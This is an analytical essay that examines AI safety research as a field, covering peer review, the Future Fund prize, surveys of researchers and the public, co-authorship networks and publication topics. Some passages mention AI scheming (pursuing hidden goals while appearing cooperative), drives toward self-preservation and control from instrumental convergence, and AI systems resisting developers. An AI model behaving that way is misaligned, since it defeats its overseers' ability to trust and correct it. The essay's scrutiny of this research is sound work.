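Forecasts also affect how people do research. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects AGI within two years may feel there is no time to stand around writing papers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests AI models, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. The belief that time is short is therefore somewhat self-protecting, because it gives people a reason to skip the outside review that might have corrected it, although skipping review is also the right choice if time really is short.

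### Research papers and who checks them

The computer scientist David Krueger once listed the reasons safety researchers outside universities gave him for avoiding academic venues: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and were too busy. There are also better reasons to avoid these venues. The publication Transformer reports that overworked academics increasingly use ChatGPT to do their reviewing, and that machine learning researchers of every kind now share papers before review.

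Research on "scheming", in which an AI system pursues hidden goals while appearing to cooperate, is the clearest example of the problems that arise without outsiders. Transformer describes a paper that compares this work with attempts to teach apes language fifty years ago, when researchers who hoped for a result read too much into the animals' behaviour. The paper notes that a small, overlapping set of authors who already expected powerful AI soon wrote most of the claims about scheming. Its writers take the risk seriously and want better experiments.

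Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a code of eight principles for safety research, including independent verification. Navaie argues that safety claims need stricter checking because safety researchers have to show that a system will not do something, even in the worst case and even if it hides its behaviour during tests, whereas ordinary AI research shows that a system can do something, usually on average. The code would make the evidence for a safety claim easier for outsiders to inspect and contest, with limits on disclosure where details could help someone cause harm, but it would not certify any system as safe.

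In a pilot study of current research practice, Navaie examined ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations in substance and four reported worst-case or adversarial results, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the share with independent verification runs from 0 to 27.8%. Only one person coded the papers. New papers are also unlikely to meet the replication criterion, since a paper can seldom cite a replication of a result it is reporting for the first time. The pilot included no papers from other areas of AI, so it can't show that alignment researchers check one another's work less than other AI researchers do.

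Preferences about method may influence the agenda more than opinions about discrimination do. For *Studying People to Study AI* (August 2026), Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 to find out why fields that aim to protect people so seldom study people, whether through interviews, experiments or fieldwork. Respondents rated how useful methods with and without human participants were for four risks, including biased decisions, the erosion of skills and human extinction.

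Technical researchers largely agreed with other researchers about how serious these risks were, including biased decisions, but differed on how to study them. Sociotechnical researchers rated methods with human participants 0.74 points more useful than methods without them. In Bo and colleagues' statistical model, that preference was 0.32 points smaller among technical researchers and 0.33 points smaller for future risks than for current ones, so a technical researcher considering a future risk would have almost no preference. Some of this is to be expected, because extinction can't be tested on human participants. But interviewees also described a dislike of messy human data, and one technical researcher thought qualitative evidence might be easier to manipulate. Several preferred "uplift" trials, which measure how much AI improves people's performance at a task. Such trials suit a framework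 about weapons much better than a study of how workers experience surveillance.

Lack of time and money also explains a lot. On average, respondents rated lack of time as the greatest obstacle, followed by lack of funding. One interviewee said a computational paper cost under $1,000, while another had abandoned a study with human participants that would have cost about $300,000. A field could neglect everyday harms for these reasons without any ideology. Bo and colleagues, who all do research with human participants, recruited mainly through one conference and reached few people in industry. They think the interviewees were probably more sympathetic to such research than other researchers are, so resistance in the wider field may be stronger than they found.

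### The AI Worldview Prize

Prize competitions let a funder state what it wants to know and see who answers. In September 2022 the Future Fund offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that would change its assumptions about AI. Beckstead, who announced the contest for the fund, wrote that "all of this AI stuff" might be "a misguided sideshow", and that learning so would change how the fund spent hundreds of millions of dollars. The main prizes depended on three propositions:

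| Proposition | Estimate in 2022 | $500,000 for lowering it to | $500,000 for raising it to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers build AGI by January 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| Developers build AGI by January 2100 | 60% | 30% | no prize |
| If AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control over it causes extinction or drastically curtails humanity's potential | 15% | 7% | 35% |

An entrant who moved the first or third estimate below 3% or above 75% could win $1.5 million. The fund also offered $200,000 for a critique that became the standard argument against one of its estimates, even if the estimate hardly moved. The numbers were Beckstead's own, and he described them as fair betting odds, not the output of a tested model.

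Few organisations offer strangers this much money to show that their main programme is a mistake. The fund also asked a panel of superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, to look for entrants its staff had wrongly passed over. If the panel thought an entrant deserved one of the largest prizes, the fund would pay at least $200,000. This counts against the charge that the community refuses to hear criticism.

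The judges were still insiders. The fund's staff made the final decisions, did not plan to read every entry, and would rely partly on "people we trust" to tell them which deserved attention. Beckstead said they liked arguments in the style of analytic philosophy, with explicit premises and probabilities, and would find technical experts more persuasive if those experts were comfortable with subjective probability. A sociologist with ten years of fieldwork on automated hiring could enter, but would have to present the findings in a form the judges already favoured.

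The choice of propositions excluded even more. Suppose an entrant accepted all three estimates but argued that the fund should spend its money on discrimination, because people who suffer now have a stronger claim than people who may never exist. That argument would not change any of the probabilities, so it could not have won any of the largest prizes. It might have won one of the smaller awards, of $15,000 to $50,000, for work that informed the fund's general outlook. The fund's statement of concerns named algorithmic bias as a challenge that AI already posed, and the concentration of power as a formidable future problem, yet none of the propositions concerned either. Rao's complaint that effective altruists express uncertainty within a model but seldom doubt the model itself fits this contest well, because the fund offered prizes for changing its estimates after it had largely settled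 which questions to ask.

Nobody found out how the judges would have treated a strong refutation, because FTX went bankrupt in November 2022 and the fund's team resigned. Beckstead wrote that the prizes were very unlikely to be paid. Open Philanthropy (2023) then ran a smaller contest that it called the "spiritual successor", offering $225,000 for six essays on either the chance of AGI by 2043 or the chance that loss of control would lead to catastrophe. Beckstead had relied heavily on Open Philanthropy's reports for his estimates, so Open Philanthropy was inviting people to test assumptions that it had helped to give the FTX fund.

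### What insiders count as mistakes

Many people in AI safety agree with parts of the critique. Between March 2023 and February 2024, Euan McLean of the research organisation FAR.AI interviewed 17 of the field's experts, a separate sample from the 17 in the 2026 study. He asked them about the movement's mistakes and reported their answers in *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024). Nine named an overreliance on abstract theory, especially the arguments of Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Eight called the field too insular, and four thought its members deferred too much to a few leaders. These counts are minimums, because McLean did not ask everyone about each criticism.

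Two of the eight said that people in AI safety had been too quick to dismiss AI ethicists' concerns about racism, sexism and concentrated power, on the grounds that extinction mattered infinitely more. Gebru alleges something similar, but these two worry about extinction themselves. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's founder, thought the dismissal was also a practical mistake, because training a language model not to produce toxic text is a good test of whether developers can align it at all, and because both fields want independent audits. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* later raised a related concern, that a technical community had sounded the alarm before building a broad coalition.

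Holly Elmore, who founded the US branch of the protest group PauseAI, suspected that the insularity was deliberate and that rationalists wanted to work only with like-minded people. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, worried about how the movement sought power. It raised large sums, sought influence in companies and governments, and, in hiring and grantmaking, favoured people who shared its concerns. Ngo said outsiders would find it hard to trust the stated motives for this behaviour. Five interviewees thought it was probably bad that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind existed, although concern about safety had helped inspire all three.

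The interviewees also disagreed with one another more than McLean had expected. Seven accepted to some degree the familiar story of a misaligned AI taking over the world, while two explicitly rejected it. Some worried more about extreme inequality or the slow collapse of institutions. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, defended the early theoretical work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, on the grounds that there were not yet models capable enough to experiment on. By the time of the interview, he thought the best work was all empirical. An epistemic culture that changes its methods when better evidence becomes available is not closed the way a cult is.

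McLean chose people partly for their diversity of views, but everyone he approached already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, so his sample can't show whether opinion ranged more widely. Many of them criticised MIRI, but no one from MIRI was available to answer.

### From presence to influence

Ahmed and her colleagues also argue that the community is sure to keep contributing to the global debate about AI, because its members now work throughout the technology industry, universities and policy organisations. Ahmed told Hendrix that its influence on the media and on policy had been "extraordinarily effective". Evidence from the four sites cannot establish that influence. A former forum member on a company's safety team may write its list of dangerous capabilities, or may fill in a list that lawyers and security officials have already agreed. To tell which happened,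 a researcher would need the drafts, the meetings and the alternatives the company rejected, as Haas's method requires.

Companies also filter what their researchers publish. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its dangers. If that is accurate, people who share the community's views can work at a company without controlling even their own papers.

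The community's members are difficult to trace. Ahmed said she and some colleagues had found forum posts advising people not to mention a project's link to effective altruism, or to play it down. A researcher who counts only those who accept the label will therefore miss some members.

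## Surveys of who belongs and who shares the concern

The best-known demographic figures for the community come from people who openly identify with effective altruism, so they exclude members who avoid the label. In the 2024 survey of effective altruists that Nolan and Forlini cite, 68.8% of respondents were men, 75% were white, and the average age was 32.4. About 70% leaned left politically and 4.5% leaned right. Almost 80% of those who named a university had attended one ranked in the top 200.

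These figures broadly fit Gebru's description of a white and male movement, although "overwhelmingly" is too strong for the gender split. They are also rough, because the 2,078 respondents chose to take part and nobody has a complete list of effective altruists to check how representative they are. The organisers suspected that less committed members were less likely to answer.

The survey is an even poorer guide to AI safety researchers. Only 18.5% of respondents gave research on any cause as their main way of doing good through a career. The survey may include people who give to malaria charities and probably misses safety researchers who dislike effective altruism. Demographic figures for safety researchers are scarce.

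AI researchers in general are more male than the effective altruists who answered the 2024 survey. In June and July 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) invited 99,516 people who had recently posted AI papers online to complete a questionnaire. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 responses, of which 81% came from men and 18% from women. If four-fifths of a company's safety team are men, the team may simply reflect the profession it hires from. The UCL paper gives no breakdown by race or political leaning, so we can't make the same comparison for those.

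A gender imbalance across the whole profession could still affect its priorities. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked respondents what worried them most about AI, 8% of women named bias, compared with 4% of men. If half the respondents had been women, and each gender had answered at the same rates, about 6% of all respondents would have named bias instead of 4.5%. On this evidence, gender balance alone would change the order of priorities only slightly.

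### How likely AI researchers think catastrophe is

The most widely quoted estimate of the danger comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. The 2,778 people who responded were 15% of those reached. To avoid attracting mainly people with strong views, the researchers kept the invitations vague about the subject and offered $50 for taking part.

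Some respondents estimated the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Grace and colleagues randomly gave each of them one of three versions of the question:

| Cause of the outcome | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
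| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Depending on the version, between 41% and 51% of respondents put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more. The median was 5% among respondents in both universities and industry. Many people outside the AI safety community therefore consider catastrophe a real possibility, unless effective altruists make up an improbably large share of authors at AI conferences.

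The exact numbers deserve little trust, and the 5% median is better read as "unlikely but not negligible" than as a measurement. Loss of control is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances of every kind. Yet the median for loss of control was twice as high, as it had been in a smaller survey in 2022. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers have no special skill at forecasting. They also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked.

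Critics object to the survey's questions as well as its numbers. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said he declined to take part because many of the questions adopted an "AI-doomer" perspective. For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines would one day outperform people at every task. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, noted that the six venues did not include the main conferences on AI ethics. Open Philanthropy's funding of the survey gives critics another reason for suspicion. Grace replied that surveys need not cover only extinction, but that at least one should cover it.

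This funding doesn't make the answers false, but it may help explain why AI researchers' views on extinction are much better known than their views on surveillance. In the same survey, Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 respondents how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The share who answered "substantial" or "extreme" was 86% for the spread of false information, 73% for dangerous groups using AI to make tools such as engineered viruses, 73% for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, and 71% for worsening economic inequality. Most of these researchers thus worry about AI helping people make weapons, one of the main categories in frontier safety frameworks, but most also worry about several harms that the frameworks usually omit.

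Grace and colleagues also asked how much society should prioritize AI safety research. For some respondents, they defined it with examples such as work on existential risk, and for others they added work on reducing bias. Across both groups, 70% wanted it to have a higher priority, and the added example made no significant difference. AI researchers as a whole don't seem to support safety research less when it includes work on bias.

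### What worries them most

O'Donovan and colleagues did not ask for probabilities because they think such questions hide the diversity of researchers' opinions. Instead, they asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers into up to three categories each. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% of answers mentioned existential risk, and 4.0% mentioned alignment and control.

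The result is good evidence that AI researchers don't rank extinction first, and equally good evidence that they don't rank discrimination first. Each respondent gave one answer, and the answers were sorted into fifty categories, so nearly every category received a small share. The UCL team presents the 3% figure as a corrective to the AI safety field's focus on speculative dangers, but only 4.5% of answers mentioned bias and 4.0% mentioned privacy, and few people would conclude that those are fringe concerns.

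The large share for malicious use is also hard to interpret. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few respondents specified what kind of misuse they had in mind. One worried about armed forces and "profit-hungry corporations". Others may have been thinking of homemade pathogens, which would put their concerns closer to those in the frameworks.

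Low participation limits both surveys. The UCL team reported a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who opened the questionnaire. The answers it analysed came from about 4% of the people it invited. Who takes part can greatly affect the results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which the audience at a Harvard event on the subject, asked beforehand, put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at about 50%. That is ten times the median that Grace and colleagues had found with a similar question. Both surveys of researchers are also old for this field, and opinions may have changed since.

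The two surveys are compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about misinformation, which is already spreading. A researcher who gives a low estimate may also take the danger seriously. Among respondents to the 2023 survey who thought superhuman AI was more likely to turn out well than badly, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

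The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in every ten million flights, whereas a 5% chance is one in twenty. Even if respondents overestimated the chance a thousandfold, it would still be far above the accident rate for flights. Price's principle justifies studying the danger, but it doesn't show that discrimination deserves less attention.

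### Why experts disagree

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind these estimates ("p(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe). Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 took part. Of these, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, and 42% that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Since 77% and 43% add up to 120%, at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both of the first two statements.

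Views differed widely by profession. On a scale where 5 means strong agreement, AI safety researchers averaged 1.6 on the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, while academics averaged 3.3 and people in industry 3.6. Safety researchers also disagreed most firmly that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. This fits Haas's idea of an epistemic community whose members share causal beliefs, but only about ten safety researchers took part. Most came through a Cambridge fellowship programme that also funded the study, so they may resemble one another more than safety researchers elsewhere do.

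Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. As evidence, 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the tendency of capable agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final aim. People who knew the idea better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. Causation could also run the other way, because people who find the danger plausible have more reason to read about it.

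Field's own experiment somewhat supports that second reading. Participants read a randomly chosen passage, either one of three warnings about technology or a news article that didn't mention AGI or extinction, and then rated the same statements again. Their opinions hardly changed, and Field could not show that any passage had an effect. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but if unfamiliarity were the main obstacle, a clear introduction to the argument should have persuaded more people.

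### What the public thinks

Concern about extinction is also common among the public. In the *Politico* poll, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of it. Nolan and Forlini present this result as a sign that opposition to AI has grown since the administration began its campaign against effective altruism, but a single poll can't show a change over time.

The share falls sharply when the wording is stronger. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters polled by the magazine *The Argument* between 29 May and 3 June 2026 said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. The two polls are compatible, because a person can see a moderate risk of something without thinking it likely. Only 6% of the voters in Jain's poll named AI as one of their two most important issues, and more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction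 likely named other issues.

Organisations that campaign on AI risk have found higher levels of concern. In a survey published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), half of Americans thought advanced AI was very likely to cause significant harm to humanity if companies developed it without proper safeguards. That condition makes the statement easier to agree with, and "significant harm" could mean much less than extinction. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86% of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. An off switch sounds like a sensible precaution for any machine, so people could want one without believing that AI might escape control.

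The public also worries about AI's everyday effects. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that seven in ten Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. O'Donovan and colleagues compared their respondents with respondents to a 2023 survey of the British public and found that both groups chose the same three harms most often from a list: disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. Tech Brew (2025) gives the figures for the researchers surveyed as 77%, 65% and 59%. These shares are much higher than those for the UCL team's open question because respondents could choose as many harms as they liked.

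### Do warnings about extinction reduce concern about other harms?

Some critics say that talk of extinction distracts from AI's everyday harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether this happens to individual readers. They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants. The first, in February 2024, involved 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, involved 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, involved 4,800 Americans.

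Hoes and Gilardi randomly divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions on a single topic, which was either AI's existential dangers, its immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. The control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the style would be the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was and how large its impact would be.

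Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen, but in the first experiment they rose by 0.18 points. In the second, the perceived impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses. The larger third experiment showed no such fall, and participants in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

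This is good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias, but the experiments could have missed other forms of distraction. Participants answered soon after reading a few headlines, and even the control group had lived through a year of news about AI and extinction, so Hoes and Gilardi measured the effect of a little more exposure, not of the whole public debate. A rating scale lets a person give two dangers the same high score, whereas a legislature with time for one AI bill, or a foundation with a fixed budget, has to choose between them. Critics such as Lazar and Nelson are mainly concerned with governments and companies, whose choices these experiments didn't cover.

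### Agreement is not independent origin

The community might have persuaded AI researchers that extinction is possible, even if every one of them now accepted it. Karanam thinks the language of existential risk has spread from "a niche, Silicon Valley ideology" into mainstream discussion. A single survey can't measure that spread, but AI Impacts has asked some of its questions repeatedly.

ChatGPT and two widely publicised open letters about the dangers of AI came out between its 2022 and 2023 surveys. The medians for the two extinction questions asked in both years stayed at 5% and 10%. On a separate question, the share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes from superhuman AI fell from 48% to 38%. These estimates should have risen if the publicity had created researchers' concern.

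That makes the 2023 letters an unlikely source of the concern, but it doesn't rule out earlier influence. Hoes and Gilardi cite a 5% median from the first survey in the series, conducted in 2016. By then Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had been in print for two years, and Yudkowsky had been writing about the danger for much longer. To measure opinion without the community's influence, someone would have had to ask AI researchers the same questions around 2000.

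Researchers can also agree that a danger exists without giving it priority. In the 2023 survey, 54% of respondents called the alignment problem very important or among the most important problems in AI, but respondents did not generally consider it more valuable to work on at the time than other problems in the field. A framework that covers loss of control but omits misinformation therefore addresses only some of these researchers' concerns.

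Some of Field's results suggest that people can arrive at the community's conclusions without reading its work. Just over half of respondents expected sufficiently advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, but only 37% knew more than the name of instrumental convergence, the theory behind that idea. At least one in seven must therefore have accepted the idea without knowing the theory. They may have worked it out for themselves or absorbed it from popular culture. One of the UCL team's respondents said that rogue superintelligence was not the worry, and described it by referring to HAL 9000, the murderous computer in a 1968 film.

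## Publication counts and co-authorship networks

Researchers report their worries in surveys, but their conference papers show what they work on and with whom. The papers also make it possible to compare AI safety with AI ethics, which Ahmed and her colleagues did not do when they described AI safety's forums and prizes. If safety researchers mostly write with one another, their field is unusually closed only if AI ethics researchers write more often with people outside their own field.

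### Who writes with whom

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) compares co-authorship in AI safety and AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conference venues between 2020 and 2025 and kept those that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. The keywords let through many irrelevant papers, so they used a language model to discard any that were mainly about something else. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions, and each agreed with it more than 90% of the time.

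The keywords also determined each paper's label. The 2,874 papers with only safety keywords counted as "pure" safety, the 2,959 with only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the 609 with both as mixed. Authors were labeled the same way, based on all their papers. Both keyword lists are broad. The ethics list includes "copyright", and the safety list includes "explainability" and "validation", so an author with a pure safety label may never have written about extinction or even advanced AI.

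Homophily is the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. Here it means the share of co-author links that join two people from the same field. Among authors with at least two papers, Roytburg and Miller found a homophily of 83.1%. That number means little without a baseline, because some links would fall within one field even if people chose their co-authors at random. The network contains 1,233 pure safety authors and 1,003 pure ethics authors. If someone drew two of these 2,236 people at random, the chance of getting two from the same field would be:

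(1,233 ÷ 2,236)² + (1,003 ÷ 2,236)² ≈ 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50

The observed figure is therefore about 33 percentage points above chance, which is still a large gap.

However, this baseline leaves out 2,328 authors with mixed labels, who make up 51% of the network. This is evidence against a complete split, because it means that most people who published at least twice used the vocabulary of both fields. The mixed authors also make the 83.1% harder to interpret. Under a strict reading of the labels, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never have written a paper together, because the keywords in their joint paper would count towards both labels. Yet the published percentages fit together exactly if every author belongs to one of two groups and about 17% of links are between the groups. Roytburg and Miller therefore seem to have used a looser rule, perhaps assigning mixed authors to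 the field in which they published more. The baseline would stay near 50% as long as the two groups were similar in size.

The labelling also inflates the result. Suppose two people choose the topic of each paper by tossing a coin, and write one paper together. That paper pushes both their labels in the same direction, so they will often get the same label even if neither prefers to work with people in their own field. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels among authors, but this doesn't correct for the inflation, because the shuffled labels no longer depend on shared papers. A fairer test would label each pair of co-authors using only the papers they wrote separately.

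For the critique, the comparison between the fields matters more than the total. Of the links that involve a safety researcher, 73.5% are with another safety researcher, and the equivalent figure for ethics is 68.2%. The overall figure is higher than both because a link between the fields lowers each field's percentage but counts only once in the total. Safety has more authors, so chance alone would give it a higher figure, about 38% against 29% for ethics. Relative to those baselines, ethics is slightly more inward-looking than safety. If AI safety is cloistered, as critics say, then on this evidence so is ethics, the field many of those critics come from.

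Roytburg and Miller also argue that a few people connect the two fields. Their abstract attributes more than 85% of the connections to 5% of papers, but the underlying results concern authors. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics researchers. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the figure was still 86.4%. Nearly all of this concentration therefore comes from the general tendency of a few prolific co-authors to connect everyone else, rather than from a gap between safety and ethics.

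The distance measure gives a similar result. Within five co-authorship steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs can reach each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random, so the fields are slightly further apart than chance would make them. Only 15.0% of ethics–ethics pairs can reach each other in five steps, compared with 23.6% of safety–safety pairs. An ethics researcher is therefore slightly more likely to be within five steps of a given safety researcher than of another given ethics researcher, which suggests that AI ethics consists of many small, scattered groups.

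### What safety papers study

A closed field can still study a wide range of harms. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, November 2026) examines what each field's papers are about. It starts from the theorist Sylvia Wynter's argument that modern Western thought treats the white, middle-class man as if he stood for all human beings. Silva and Oduro reasoned that if AI safety has inherited this habit, it will treat harm to Black people as "bias" and reserve the word "catastrophe" for dangers that would reach everyone. They derived three predictions about published papers from this and specified which results would contradict each.

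The study used the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. A language model first sorted the papers into four classes: ethics, safety, reliability and explainability, or general machine learning. It classed borderline papers as ethics or safety, which produced 8,374 candidates. A related model with longer instructions then removed papers in which ethics or safety was only a side note, leaving 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers. It also recorded each remaining paper's topic and methods, and whether its abstract mentioned race or harm to people.

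Silva and Oduro checked the labels by using a model from a different company to repeat both stages on samples of papers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.70 for whether an abstract mentions harm to people and 0.91 for whether it names Black communities. It was only 0.46 for whether ethics or safety was central enough for a paper to stay in the study, so the totals are less certain than the findings about race and harm. One of the researchers judged all 131 labels on which the models differed and sided with the original label 96 times. Nobody checked the papers on which both models agreed, so any mistakes the models shared remain.

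The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of all accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Ethics papers grew from 318 to 1,213 and stayed between 5% and 7% of the total, so safety overtook ethics in 2025. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a separate count posted on an effective altruism forum, found similar growth at three machine learning conferences, where safety's share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

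Ethics research did not shrink across the ten conferences as safety research grew, as some critics would expect. It might have grown faster if safety had not attracted so many researchers, but publication counts can't show that. Much of safety's growth may also have come from there being more systems to study. Silva and Oduro define safety as research on "highly capable" systems, few of which existed in 2020. They observe that red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses, grew as companies released chatbots.

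The two fields differ much more in content than in size:

| Share of papers that | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| use automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| include a study of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| draw on deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| include an audit | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| name Black or African-diaspora communities | 0% | 1.8% |

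The rows on methods fit what Bo and colleagues heard from technical researchers, who were less inclined to use human participants. But ethics researchers also rely mostly on automated metrics, and only about one in ten ethics papers studies people. The last row shows that papers in both fields rarely name Black communities. Just 77 of the 4,226 ethics papers do, although this is a minimum because the model missed some abstracts that only implied them.

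### Which results follow from the definition

Silva and Oduro deliberately chose a narrow definition of safety, which they think most companies' frameworks use. It covers research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Under their rules, a paper on social bias in a language model counts as ethics unless it treats the bias mainly as a frontier safety problem. A paper showing that a chatbot disparages Black users would therefore usually count as ethics, which helps explain why so few safety papers mention race.

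A similar choice affects the 11.3% figure. Silva and Oduro's model did not count an abstract as mentioning harm to people if it referred only to catastrophic risk or to "harmful content" in general. A paper about preventing an engineered pandemic could therefore count as mentioning no harm to people. The figure shows how rarely safety abstracts mention harm to particular groups or harm from everyday use, and shouldn't be read as the share of safety researchers who care about people.

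Interpretability, the study of how models work internally, further lowers the share of safety abstracts that mention harm to people. It makes up more than a third of the safety papers, and only 2% of its abstracts mention such harm. Without it, the share would be about 16%, still far below the 77.8% for ethics. The contrast is therefore real, though its exact size depends on the rules.

Silva and Oduro acknowledge that their finding about race is "partly true by construction", and they offer three measures that they consider independent of the class labels. One is how often safety papers mention race. Only eight do, and six of those mention it only as a feature of a dataset. But this measure isn't independent, because the definition of a safety paper determines which papers are counted. The definition makes a low number likely, but it doesn't require zero, since a safety paper can still name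 Black people as one of the groups that a model might harm. If safety papers had named Black communities as often as ethics papers did, about 40 would have done so.

Another measure is the vocabulary researchers use. Of 254 papers that focus on race, only three describe racial harm in the language of safety. The model recorded this separately from each paper's class, but it had been told the class, which may have influenced its answer. Some of these papers found that safety measures themselves cause racial harm. Filters for toxic text and hate speech, and training meant to align models, worked worse for speakers of African American English or harmed them in other ways. If a developer installs such a filter for safety, the filter's failures seem to belong to the field of safety too.

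Of these measures, place of publication depends least on how "safety" is defined. Three ethics conferences published 55% of the papers that focus on race but only 2.5% of all papers in the study. Machine learning conferences published 76.5% of all papers but only 12% of those on race. Research on racial harm is therefore rare at the conferences where most safety research appears. The reason is less clear, since researchers who study discrimination have good reason to submit their work to ethics conferences.

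### The missing research on catastrophe

Silva and Oduro found that only 28 papers, or 1.3% of safety research, were mainly about the dangers that dominate public debate and company frameworks. This is evidence against the idea that people who fear extinction have taken over AI research. Of the 28, fourteen were about scheming and deception, eleven about dangerous-capability tests, two about controlling AI systems that might resist their developers, and one about biological risk. By comparison, 761 papers were about interpretability, 422 about red-teaming, and 398 about alignment training.

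The count of 28 is probably too low even for these ten conferences, because each paper was counted under only one main topic. A paper about tricking a model into explaining how to make a toxin, for example, would probably be counted under red-teaming. But most of the safety papers at these conferences are about understanding, attacking or adjusting language models, which is work that developers would want even if nobody had worried about extinction.

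This weakens the simple version of the critique but may strengthen another. Companies test their models for help with biological weapons and for signs of autonomy. Hardly any peer-reviewed conference research is about those categories, so they must have come mainly from somewhere else. Publication counts can't show whether they came from the network critics describe or from security officials and biologists.

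There is good evidence that research on catastrophe appears outside conferences. Silva and Oduro may have missed some of it because they excluded workshops, journals, preprints and industry reports. Many alignment researchers publish on LessWrong first, and companies also put research on their own websites. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) found no Anthropic papers in the large research database they used for *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, and had to collect them from the company's site.

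Some research may never be published. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney and Guest, 2024) notes that companies can have good reasons to withhold safety research, for example if attackers could learn from it which protections they need to overcome. That applies especially to biological risk, so having only one conference paper on the subject may reflect caution more than neglect.

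This reply answers the charge that safety researchers ignore the dangers they warn about, but it raises another problem. If research on scheming and biological weapons mostly appears on forums and company websites, or is never published, then the work behind the most consequential risk categories has probably had the least peer review. Navaie's call for independent verification would apply especially to that work.

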